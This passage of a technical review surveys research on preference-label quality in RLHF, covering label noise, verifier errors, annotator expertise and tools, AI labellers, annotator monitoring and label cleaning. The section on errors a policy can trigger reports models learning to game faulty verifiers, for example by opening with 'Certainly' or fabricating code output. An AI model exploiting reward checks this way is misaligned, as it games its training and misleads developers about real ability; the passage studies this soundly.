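Tien and colleagues then added label noise, in one version by sampling labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities. In the datasets for which they give a figure, this made fewer than 3% of the labels wrong. They compared the learned rewards with the true one using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. Its value depends on the situations over which it is computed. For the feeding task, the results were:

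| Labels | Distance from true reward, on the training data | Distance from true reward, on data from policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from noisy labels appeared closer to the true reward on the training data but was further from it on the data the policy reached. Held-out accuracy was also misleading, because with two of the four kinds of noise it was at least as high as with correct labels, yet the policies were far worse. If the same happens in language models, cleaner labels could improve policies more than the change in reward model accuracy suggests.

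The evidence for that is thin. The distances are averages over three runs of one task, the gaps are about 0.03, and the networks had only two hidden layers. In the reaching task with the largest dataset, noise slightly reduced the policy's drift from the training data instead of increasing it. Changing only the size of the reward network also produced the reversal. The larger network was closer to the true reward than the smaller one on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the policy's data (0.707 against 0.598). Label noise seems to be one of several things that worsen generalization error.

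### Random errors in the reward

Other experiments add errors to the reward itself while the policy trains. Most of them use mathematics problems, where a program called a verifier compares the final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 or 0. If the verifier flips the reward at random at a rate e, right answers earn 1 − 2e more than wrong ones on average. Random label flips in preference data shrink the better response's lead by the same factor. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, predicts slower learning as long as this factor is positive and collapse when it is negative.

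Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that training tolerated a large share of flipped rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO, flipping the rewards for all sampled answers to a randomly chosen share of questions. With 40% of rewards flipped, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with none flipped. At 50%, where the reward is random, training collapsed.

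Other models tolerate less noise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30% flips in the same experiments, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that rate. The survey also cites a study of code generation in which flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues had expected flips on single answers to have little effect on the final result.

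Part of Qwen's tolerance comes from what it had learned before this training. In another test, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy still reached 70.2%, probably because much of the training brought out reasoning the model had learned earlier. Accuracy then declined because the model kept revisiting its reasoning and ran out of space before giving an answer. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly found that models withstand bad rewards on tasks they already handle well, but gain little from such rewards on other tasks.

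Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that real verifiers don't err at random, because a wrong entry in an answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. They rechecked a dataset of supposedly wrong answers from an earlier study and found that at least 16% were right. After removing these, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on answer keys that were entirely wrong. It scored 9% lower on MATH-500 than the model trained on correct keys, and about the same as one whose reward checked only the answer's format.

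The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. With 10% of the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang measured only a 1.5% loss. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer and found results close to clean training in most settings with up to 30% of keys wrong. Human errors may do more harm. When Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 training examples for writing database queries, models trained on the original set were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected set.

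### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

A policy can learn to trigger labeling errors that depend on the text of its answer, but not random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of error on arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. They then made the verifier accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", a 7-billion-parameter model learned to open with it and stopped improving at 64% accuracy, compared with 86% under a correct verifier. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up the output, and accuracy fell below 1%.

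The two words led to different outcomes because they came with different behaviour. Answers that began with "Certainly" tended to contain sound reasoning, so rewarding the word did limited damage, whereas answers with Python code were usually wrong. The outcome also depended on how often the untrained model used the phrase, since a rare phrase that goes with bad answers tends to disappear before the policy can exploit it.

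The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict how much its errors harmed the policy. In one test by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one. When they halved the accepted range, so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the correct answer, the verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the policy ended up worse. The one-sided error probably pushed the policy steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

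A preference reward model makes errors of this second kind even if it learned from randomly flipped labels. Training averages out many of the flips, but the remaining error is a fixed function of the text. If the reward model overrates a response, it will do so every time it scores that response, and reinforcement learning will make the response more common. Qwen's tolerance of 40% flipped rewards is therefore not evidence that a developer can train a reward model on a dataset with 40% wrong labels.

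Lv and colleagues also tested learned reward errors by training policies on open-ended questions with reward models of different accuracy. The reward models with 85% and 75% accuracy led to similar policies, but the one with 65% accuracy led to a clearly worse policy. Lv and colleagues describe the tolerance for reward errors as weaker here than in mathematics. The least accurate model's scores also varied much less, so its accuracy may not be the only cause of the worse policy.

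Occasional correct judgements of the policy's current answers can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct verifier once every ten steps, the policies that had stopped improving mostly recovered. Preventing collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the model kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning, so the faulty verifier accepted every answer and only the correct verifier still provided a training signal.

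### More data for facts and for tastes

If generalization error comes from too little data, a much larger dataset should reduce it. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and labeled the answer with more net votes as preferred. These training labels are far from perfect, but some of the test pairs have checkable answers, so wrong test labels can't explain the mistakes on those pairs.

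The benefit of more data depended on the test. On pairs in which one response contained a planted error or missed the point, the loss fell steadily for models of every size. On objective tests, such as mathematics, code and factual questions, the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some of these tests but got worse on harder ones, and the smallest model didn't improve on any. More labels could not make up for a small reward model on the objective tests.

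On subjective preferences, more data didn't lower the loss for any model. This held for votes by the public, labels from GPT-4, and HelpSteer2, whose trained annotators follow detailed guidelines. One possible reason is that the loss penalizes confidence on disputed pairs. If a quarter of test labels are wrong, a model that always gives the better response a 95% probability has a loss of 0.79, worse than the 0.69 from guessing. But more data still didn't help after Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores and adjusted for length and formatting, although the largest model then did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on most of these tests. They suspect that forum voters and the test annotators want different things. If so, the remaining error comes from a mismatch in preferences, which more votes can't correct.

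Their results on length help answer a question left open by Stiennon and colleagues' edited summaries, which is whether a reward model learns a length bias from its annotators or adds one of its own. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Its choices followed length more closely than the voters' choices did, and the excess shrank with more data and larger models. Some excess is unavoidable when a model has little else to go on. If longer answers win 60% of the time and length is the only clue, a model is most accurate when it always picks the longer answer. More data gave the model better clues, and its accuracy rose on pairs in which voters preferred the shorter answer and stayed about the same on those in which they preferred the longer one.

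The effect on a policy depended on whether the judge also favoured longer answers. Wang and colleagues had their reward models pick the best of 256 responses from a 7-billion-parameter model. With more training data, the reward models picked shorter responses. Results kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs on Arena Hard, a benchmark that instructs its AI judge to value concise answers. On AlpacaEval, whose judge favours longer answers, the 72-billion-parameter reward model did best after only 600,000 pairs.

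## Comparisons of more expert and better-equipped annotators

Developers can try to make preference labels more accurate by hiring specialists, giving annotators better tools, or having language models do part of the work. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of such an effort in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million public preference pairs, had people check a small share, and trained eight reward models on the 26 million pairs that remained after filtering.

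### How the Skywork pipeline works

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Before anyone judged a pair, a language model wrote notes on it: the type of task, whether the choice is objective, how controversial it is, what a user would want from an answer, and a guideline for judging that pair. Each round then had four steps.

1. Human annotators judged a set of pairs with the help of the notes. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They could consult chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves.
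2. The team trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, and tested it on the human-verified pairs.
3. A search program looked for similar pairs in the unverified pool. If the reward model ranked a human-verified pair wrongly, the program fetched eight similar ones. If it ranked the pair correctly with probability p, the program fetched 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a confident success (p = 0.9) brought in one new pair and a narrow one (p = 0.6) brought in four.
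4. Several language models labelled the new pairs. Their prompts included up to eight similar pairs with human labels as examples. The team combined repeated answers from each model, then combined the models.

The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human annotators. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's original label, the team kept the label. Otherwise, they used the language models' judgment. The team also trained another reward model on only the human-verified pairs. They kept pairs whose original label agreed with this model and with either the first reward model or the language models.

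Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 100,000 labels, or 0.4% of the final training set.

### What guidance and tools add

Liu and colleagues ran an experiment within the first round to find out which part of the human work mattered. The same annotators labelled three separate sets of pairs. The sets had a similar mix of tasks, but the annotators had a different amount of help with each. The score is an average over reward model benchmarks.

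| What the annotators had | Reward model score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model, no new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus the language model's notes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and chatbots | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Plain human labels may have added nothing. The three sets of pairs were not perfectly matched, and reward models trained on them before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points. The 2.8-point difference between plain labels and the full protocol is too large for this mismatch to explain.

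The same people worked under all three conditions, so the experiment measures the value of better equipment, not of expertise. Part of the gain may come from annotators passing on chatbots' verdicts. The team also discarded pairs that annotators couldn't decide, so better tools may have changed which pairs stayed in the data as well as their labels. Since the rest of the pipeline stayed the same, the better labels presumably also served as better examples for the language models.

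The team then relabelled the human-verified pairs in four ways and counted how often each method reproduced the original label.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with retrieved human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The reference labels come from the team's own protocol, so these figures measure each method's agreement with that protocol and only indirectly its accuracy. If a chatbot misled the original annotator, a person who later judged the pair correctly without help is marked wrong. The full method also has an advantage because its examples come from the same collection as the test pairs.

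If the reference labels are correct and the errors are random, moving from people without tools to the full method lowers the flip rate on objective pairs from 19% to 7%. By the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, this is equivalent to having 1.9 times as many labels. On subjective pairs, the flip rate falls from 24% to 16%, which is equivalent to 1.7 times as many. Earlier studies suggest that doubling the data adds roughly one to five points of reward model accuracy, so a gain of 2.8 points is about what one would expect from removing random errors.

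### Human guidance at scale

In an early version of the project, training on 12 million additional uncurated pairs did not improve the team's initial reward model. Merging all the popular public preference datasets gave a score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 of the best single dataset. Random errors should have averaged out over millions more pairs, so the plateau suggests that the errors follow patterns, or that the public labels reflect different preferences from those in the benchmarks.

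The team also tested a version of the first stage in which language models and a reward model filtered the data without human-labelled examples. After eight rounds the scores were:

| Treatment of the pairs | Without human guidance | With human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect pairs removed | 74.2 | 79.0 |
| Suspect pairs reversed and kept | 74.5 | 83.0 |

Uncurated pairs gave a score of 72.2. Liu and colleagues emphasize the gap between 83 with human guidance and a plateau at 74 to 75 without it, but about half of that gap appears only when they reverse the suspect labels. Reversal added 4 points with guidance and almost nothing without it, probably because the guided filter was better at finding labels that were wrong. The unguided version also seems to have used reward models from the guided pipeline. If so, it had some indirect human help, and the true gap could be larger.

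### From the reward model to the policy

The Skywork team trained policies from two base language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, by reinforcement learning against two new reward models and two older ones. Each policy's score is its average over four benchmarks of open-ended questions.

| Reward model | Preference pairs | Reward model score | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
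| Older, Llama 3.1 8B | 80,000 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older, Gemma 2 27B | 80,000 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New, Qwen3 4B | 26 million | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New, Llama 3.1 8B | 26 million | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Better reward models gave better policies in both columns. Whether reinforcement learning was worthwhile could depend on the reward model. The Llama policy scored 33.2 when trained to imitate example answers, but lower after reinforcement learning with the weakest reward model.

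The cleanest comparison is between the two Llama-based reward models, because they share a base model. The new one scored 16.7 points higher, and the policies trained against it gained 9.3 and 6.4 points. But it was also trained on 325 times as many pairs, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better labels. Adding pairs helped only after curation, which makes the effects of volume and quality hard to separate. According to the team, 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The paper reports no policy trained against that smaller-data version, though one would have been informative.

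The base model matters too, and the benchmark average reflects its effect poorly. The larger of the two older reward models, which learned from the same data, scored only 2.1 points higher on the benchmarks, yet its policies scored 2.8 and 3.1 points higher. The better of the two new reward models scored 8 points higher, but its policies gained only 2.7 and 2.1 points. Each point of reward model score therefore corresponded to between 0.3 and 1.5 points of policy score. At those rates, the 2.8 points from guidance and tools would correspond to a policy gain of between one and four points.

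Two features of the test may also have favoured the new reward models. The prompts for reinforcement learning came from the team's own pool of preference data, so the new models had probably already seen many of them. Language models both graded the policies and labelled most of the new training pairs, so any bias shared by the graders and labellers would raise the scores.

### Specialists against general annotators

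The Skywork annotators made up for limited expertise with tools. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia instead hired specialists and banned language model tools, but allowed web searches. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, work experience to judge code, and fluency to judge responses in other languages. More than 6,400 people took part, with three to five judging each pair.

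The specialists agreed with one another no more than the general annotators did. Weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.89 for science, 0.90 for code, and 0.90 for general questions. All three figures overstate agreement because the team first dropped outlying labels and pairs with large disagreements.

The team trained a reward model on each part of the data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested each one on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, which measures how well a model recognizes correct answers to hard questions.

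| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General annotators | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science specialists | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code specialists | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| All three | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The science specialists' labels were about as useful as nearly four times as many general labels. This is the most encouraging result here for paying for expertise, but the specialists also judged different prompts, and science questions might be more useful for training a reward model regardless of who labels them. Adding both specialist groups' labels to the general data raised the scores by 2.8 and 4.0 points while making the dataset three quarters larger.

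The results for code specialists suggest that annotation instructions can cancel out the benefit of expertise. A reward model trained only on the specialists' labels scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, while one trained on general annotators' labels scored 59.5%. There are only 42 such questions, so the gap is two answers, but the specialists' labels brought no advantage. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause was their own guidelines, under which annotators weighed comments and coding style as well as correctness, whereas JudgeBench scores only correctness.

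They also trained policies by reinforcement learning and tested them on the 500 difficult user requests in Arena Hard.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy on Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 62.4 |
| Multilingual annotators | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| Older Nvidia model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |
| General, science and code annotators | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |

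The multilingual reward model had the best RM-Bench score but produced the weakest of the three trained policies. This doesn't necessarily mean its labels were worse, because each policy was trained on the prompts from its own reward model's training set. The multilingual policy was therefore trained largely on requests in Chinese, Korean, French and other languages, then tested mostly in English. To compare annotators, a developer would have to train every policy on the same prompts.

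### People against AI annotators

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared human labels with GPT-4o labels for Chinese, again with a single base model (a 72-billion-parameter Qwen). Human annotators ranked about five responses to each prompt through a series of three-way comparisons, which were split among different people. When the results formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, an algorithm treated those responses as tied.

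| Training labels | Public prompts | User instructions | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 37,618 pairs | 85.2% | 82.3% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o, 332,370 pairs | 77.8% | 74.3% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o, filtered by a reward model trained on the human labels | 83.7% | 82.1% | 90.9% |
| Human plus filtered GPT-4o | 85.7% | 83.2% | 91.9% |

The human labels produced scores about eight points higher than the GPT-4o labels, with one-ninth as many pairs. The first two columns favour the human labels because the test labels there come from the same kind of annotators and the same procedure. But the human labels also led by 7.5 points on RewardBench, an external test in English. Some of RewardBench's reference labels come from GPT-4, which if anything should favour the GPT-4o labels.

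GPT-4o's labels also show signs of a bias toward longer responses. The responses it preferred averaged 458 characters and the ones it rejected 394, a difference of 16%. For the human annotators, the difference was under 2%. When Wen and colleagues balanced the GPT-4o data so that the longer response won as often as the shorter one, accuracy rose by one to three points on the Chinese tests and by four on RewardBench. Filtering with the human-trained reward model improved accuracy at least twice as much on each test, and made the AI labels perform almost as well as the human ones.

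Who labels the test set also matters. The team ran best-of-32 sampling with 26 reward models and checked which benchmarks predicted the results. Their benchmark predicted them better with human labels than with GPT-4o's, even on tasks where GPT-4o judged the final responses. They did not compare policies from the reward models in the table, so they did not measure how human labels affect the policy.

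In the Skywork team's survey of public datasets, a reward model trained on 100,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena predicted other Arena votes better than one trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled (69.4% against 64.4%). On RewardBench, the UltraFeedback model did much better (85.0% against 74.5%). Neither group of annotators is better in general, because the two tests favour different preferences.

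### Dividing the work and paying for it

One compromise is to send each pair to whichever annotator, human or model, judges it best. After months of annotation, Liu and colleagues concluded that language models with tools are better for mathematics, code and fact-checking, where many human annotators lack the knowledge to decide. Consistent with this, a panel of all the language models they had used for labelling beat their best reward model on two tests with checkable answers (89.6% against 87.2%, and 87.8% against 83.4%) but lost to it at predicting human votes (75.7% against 79.8%).

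Their agreement table fits that advice less well. On objective pairs, language models alone matched the reference 75% of the time, compared with 81% for people without tools. Some of the models had no web search, which may explain part of the gap. None of these studies compared a routing rule with a random division of the same work. The right rule will also have changed, because GPT-4o and the other models that did most of this labelling are far weaker than current ones.

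A human label in the Skywork project took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost 10 to 70 cents. The authors who helped label were unpaid, so a company would probably spend more. For planning, the team assumes 50 cents for a human label, 5 cents for a language model's label guided by human examples, and 1 cent for an automatic check in the second stage.

At those prices, the Cheems human labels would have cost about $19,000 and the GPT-4o labels about $17,000. For similar money, the smaller human dataset gave the better reward model, and using both datasets gave the best. The Skywork team's sample budget is less reliable. It divides $50,000 equally between 50,000 human labels and a mixture of 500,000 language model labels and several million automatic checks, but the 500,000 labels alone would use up the mixture's $25,000, leaving nothing for the automatic checks.

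### How developers check annotators

Expertise helps little if annotators stop paying attention, so developers also have to monitor them. Their practices have varied from the start. OpenAI selected annotators for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Anthropic's 2022 project on helpful and harmless assistants did not filter annotators by agreement, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and removed only a few whose work was very poor.

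The usual way to check annotators is to have an expert relabel a sample of each one's pairs. In their study of annotator monitoring, Liu, Wang and colleagues show why this takes so many pairs when preferences are divided. Suppose 70% of people would prefer one response in each pair, and the expert always picks the majority's choice. A fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 70% of the time. An annotator who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% of the time. The expert must relabel about 560 pairs for the difference between 66% and 70% to equal two standard errors.

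Showing an annotator some pairs twice detects guessing better than comparing their answers with an expert's. If careful annotators repeat their own answer 90% of the time, an annotator who guesses on a fifth of the pairs repeats theirs 82% of the time, and about 90 repeated pairs are enough to tell the two apart. This advantage disappears when one response is clearly better, because a careful annotator then agrees with the expert about as often as with their own earlier answer.

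Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that, even under ideal conditions, an expert would need to check 100 to 500 pairs per annotator on the real datasets UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. For an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's labels, so the company might as well have the expert do the labelling.

Because repeated pairs miss consistent mistakes, mathematics and code, where a right answer exists, still require questions with known answers or expert review.

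Evaluating the trained policy cannot replace either check. A developer pools labels from many annotators, often adds AI labels, and evaluates the policy on dozens of measures, so the effect of one annotator's carelessness is not visible in the results.

The results of monitoring can also determine pay. In the same study's economic model, an employer who can't observe effort directly is worse off than one who can. If pay rises in proportion to the annotator's agreement rate, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of monitored labels. With a single all-or-nothing bonus, it shrinks more slowly, as 1/√(n log n).

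Ordinary users of a chatbot are a cheaper source of labels, and they know better than any hired annotator what they wanted from their own prompts. But a company can't plant test questions among them or ask them to judge the same pair twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose drawing the two responses from models of different strength. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, and a user pays attention to a share η of the pairs and guesses on the rest, that user picks the stronger model with probability

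½ + η(μ − ½).

With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and one who always guesses picks it 50%. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness, η, from their record, and the developer drops the users with the lowest values. The method can't distinguish a careless user from one who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style, so it may also filter out users with minority tastes.

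### Varying only the annotator

Cai and Li also come closest to a controlled test of how annotator quality affects the policy, because they changed only the users' attentiveness and then trained policies with DPO. They simulated 400 users, using a reward model to make each user's choices when the user was "attentive" and random guesses otherwise. In one setting, a fifth of the users guessed on 80% of their pairs and the rest on 2%, for an overall flip rate of about 9%. Dropping the fifth of users with the lowest estimated attentiveness raised the policy's win rate over the starting model from 63% to 67% on one set of prompts and from 67% to 73% on another, even though it left fewer labels. Removing exactly the inattentive users would have cut the flip rate to 1%. The gain is in line with the earlier finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that, at moderate noise, lowering the flip rate by ten percentage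 points raises the win rate by less than ten points.

Guessing produces random errors, however, and the main reason to use experts is to avoid systematic ones, such as preferring a confident wrong answer because the annotator can't follow the argument. No study described here varies expertise alone and then measures the policy. The Skywork experiment varied tools and measured only the reward model. Nvidia's specialists and general annotators judged different prompts. Cheems compared labels from people with labels from a model, but used different numbers of pairs.

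A proper test would have general annotators, specialists and well-equipped annotators label the same pairs under the same instructions. The researchers would train a reward model on each set of labels, starting from the same base model, then optimize a copy of the same policy against each reward model using the same prompts. Judges from outside the three groups would compare the resulting policies. Some of the prompts in this comparison would have checkable answers, so that the result wouldn't depend solely on shared tastes. At the Skywork team's prices, labelling 50,000 pairs three times would cost between $15,000 and $105,000, and somewhat more with specialists' wages.

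## Comparisons of label cleaning and noise-robust training

Developers who can't afford better annotators can clean the labels they already have or train with a noise-robust loss. Label cleaning removes or reverses suspect preference labels before training. A noise-robust loss leaves the dataset unchanged and alters the training objective so that wrong labels do less harm. Either approach can improve the policy, but many of the tested methods produced worse policies than plain training on the original labels.

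### How the methods find suspect labels

*Clean First, Align Later* introduces PrefCleanBench, a benchmark that compares 13 cleaning methods, which are variants of five approaches. The computing times in the table are for four H200 GPUs.

| Approach | Which pairs it flags | Cost on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher | About $350 |
| Score gap | Eight models trained on the same labels give the preferred response the smallest lead, or none | Under 16 hours |
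| Outside vote | Most, or all, of six public reward models score the rejected response higher | Under 6 hours |
| Prompt tags | The prompt covers few topics, or topics already in the selection | Over 24 hours |
| Instruction-following difficulty | The prompt does little to help a language model predict the response | Under 6 hours |

The difficulty measure divides the response's perplexity given the prompt by its perplexity without the prompt. A ratio above 1 means the prompt made the response harder to predict. The tag methods keep 6,000 prompts without using the labels.

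Score gaps tend to miss systematic errors because the models producing the scores learned from the same labels. Outside reward models can catch a bias that the annotators share, unless those models have it too.

### Reward models that contradict their own training labels

The score-gap approach comes from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, shuffling the data differently each time, and averaged the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses for each pair. The average gap was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning the models scored the rejected response higher on average even after training on the label. In one such pair, with a gap of −5.86, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph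 of sensible advice.

To check whether the gap predicts labeling errors, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs, sorted them by gap and split them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 16% of the labels in the group with the lowest gaps, 54% in the group nearest zero, and 96% in the group with the highest. Reversing the labels in the lowest group would therefore raise agreement from 16% to 84%, but reversing those in the group nearest zero would lower it from 54% to 46%.

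They then split the training data into tenths by gap and trained a separate reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set. After they reversed the labels in those two tenths, models trained on them did about as well as models trained on normal data.

This result is weaker evidence of wrong labels than it looks. The method selects pairs whose labels contradict the pattern in the rest of the dataset, and the validation labels follow that same pattern. A model trained only on the selected pairs will therefore have low validation accuracy whether or not their labels are correct. Suppose annotators favour long answers too much, and the lowest tenth contains the cases where they correctly chose a short one. Reversing those labels would raise validation accuracy but strengthen the bias toward long answers. GPT-4's judgments are better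 evidence because they don't come from the same annotators.

On the full dataset, the team reversed the labels of only the lowest 10%. The ordinary reward model's accuracy peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then fell, while the accuracy of the model trained on the repaired labels held steady. The ordinary model's peak accuracy was higher when measured against the original validation labels, but not against GPT-4's labels.

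*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the work, reports results for policies trained with PPO. GPT-4 compared each policy with one trained with the ordinary reward model, using 100 prompts per test. The policy whose reward model was trained on reversed labels won 66 comparisons and lost 10 on harmful prompts, but won 20 and lost 20 on helpfulness. On summaries it won 53 and lost 42, a difference that could be due to chance. Reversing labels clearly helped only on harmful prompts, where the researchers suspect that HH-RLHF has more wrong labels.

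### Thirteen methods on four datasets

PrefCleanBench trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the preferred responses in each dataset, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the policy's responses. The table gives the average score for six of the methods.

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
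| Majority vote, pairs removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, labels reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, pairs removed | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o judge, pairs removed | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Score gap, pairs removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Prompts with the most tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Of the 13 methods, only removing the pairs that a majority of reward models voted against raised the policy's score on all four datasets. In 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, the policy scored lower than with no cleaning.

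The gains from majority-vote removal on UltraFeedback (0.14) and HelpSteer2 (0.33) may be noise. Removing 20% of pairs instead of 10% changed a method's scores by up to 0.45 on UltraFeedback and 0.88 on HelpSteer2, in no consistent direction. The benchmark doesn't report repeated training runs.

Results were similar with four other base models, which ranged from 1 to 7 billion parameters. Majority-vote removal always raised the score on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but it lowered the score on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 in five of eight cases.

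The researchers also replaced DPO with seven other algorithms. Removal raised the score in 26 of 28 cases. The two exceptions were KTO, which learns from responses marked good or bad, whose score on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 3.83 to 3.37, and CPO, a relative of DPO, whose score on HelpSteer2 fell from 6.92 to 4.31. On 70.5% of prompts, however, GPT-4o judged the CPO policy trained on cleaned data at least as good as the one trained on uncleaned data.

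Some of the benefit probably comes from something other than fixing wrong labels. Keeping the 6,000 HH-RLHF prompts with the most tags, without checking any labels, produced more than half the gain of the majority vote. Cleaning also changes the responses that the model imitates before DPO begins. Removing pairs deletes poor examples from that stage, and reversing labels adds responses that annotators had rejected. The benchmark doesn't separate this effect from the effect of changing the preference pairs.

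On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six reward models voted against nearly halved the score, but removing all the pairs that a majority voted against, which include the unanimous ones, raised it by a third. This difference remains unexplained. The dataset consists of harmful prompts, so small changes to the data might switch a policy between refusing and complying, but the researchers didn't test this.

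### Removing or reversing

The benchmark tested five rules for flagging suspect pairs, and removing the flagged pairs scored higher than reversing their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. The Skywork project found that reversing worked better. When guided by humans, it added four points to the reward model's score.

This is partly because many flagged pairs have no correct label. PrefCleanBench examined by hand 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged. Many of the prompts were greetings, vague questions, or requests for product descriptions that included no product data. Both responses to such prompts tend to be generic or made up, and reversing the label doesn't improve either.

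The filter's accuracy also matters. Liu and colleagues sampled pairs that different filters would keep or reverse and asked people to judge them. People agreed with only 57% and 61% of the reversals from two older reward models. Combining those two models gave 60%, no better than the stronger one alone. People agreed with 92% of the reversals from the team's own filter, which used two reward models built with human-verified labels.

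If the human verdicts are correct, reversing the flagged labels lowers their flip rate with all three filters, from 57% to 43% with the weakest, from 61% to 39% with the next, and from 92% to 8% with the guided one. But a developer could also discard the flagged pairs, and reversing them gives a cleaner dataset than discarding them only if the reversed labels are more accurate than the labels the filter kept.

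In the next table, we assume that each filter flags a quarter of the dataset. The last two columns show how many clean labels 100 original pairs are equivalent to under the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule.

| Filter | Reversals people agreed with | Kept labels people agreed with | Flip rate after removal | Flip rate after reversal | Clean labels after removal | Clean labels after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
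| Older, 8B | 57% | 69% | 31% | 34% | 11 | 10 |
| Older, 27B | 61% | 72% | 28% | 31% | 15 | 15 |
| Human-guided | 92% | 86% | 14% | 13% | 39 | 56 |

With the older reward models, reversal leaves a higher flip rate than removal, and the extra pairs barely offset this. With the guided filter, reversal gives a slightly lower flip rate than removal and 33% more pairs, so the dataset is worth over 40% more. This fits the Skywork result that reversal added almost nothing without human guidance.

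It also suggests why reversal did badly in PrefCleanBench, whose committee of six included a version of the older 27-billion-parameter model. The committee's vote may be more accurate than a single model, but the benchmark has no verified labels to check this against. On HH-RLHF, reversing the labels that the committee unanimously rejected scored higher than removing them (6.84 against 6.28), which would be expected if unanimous verdicts are more often right.

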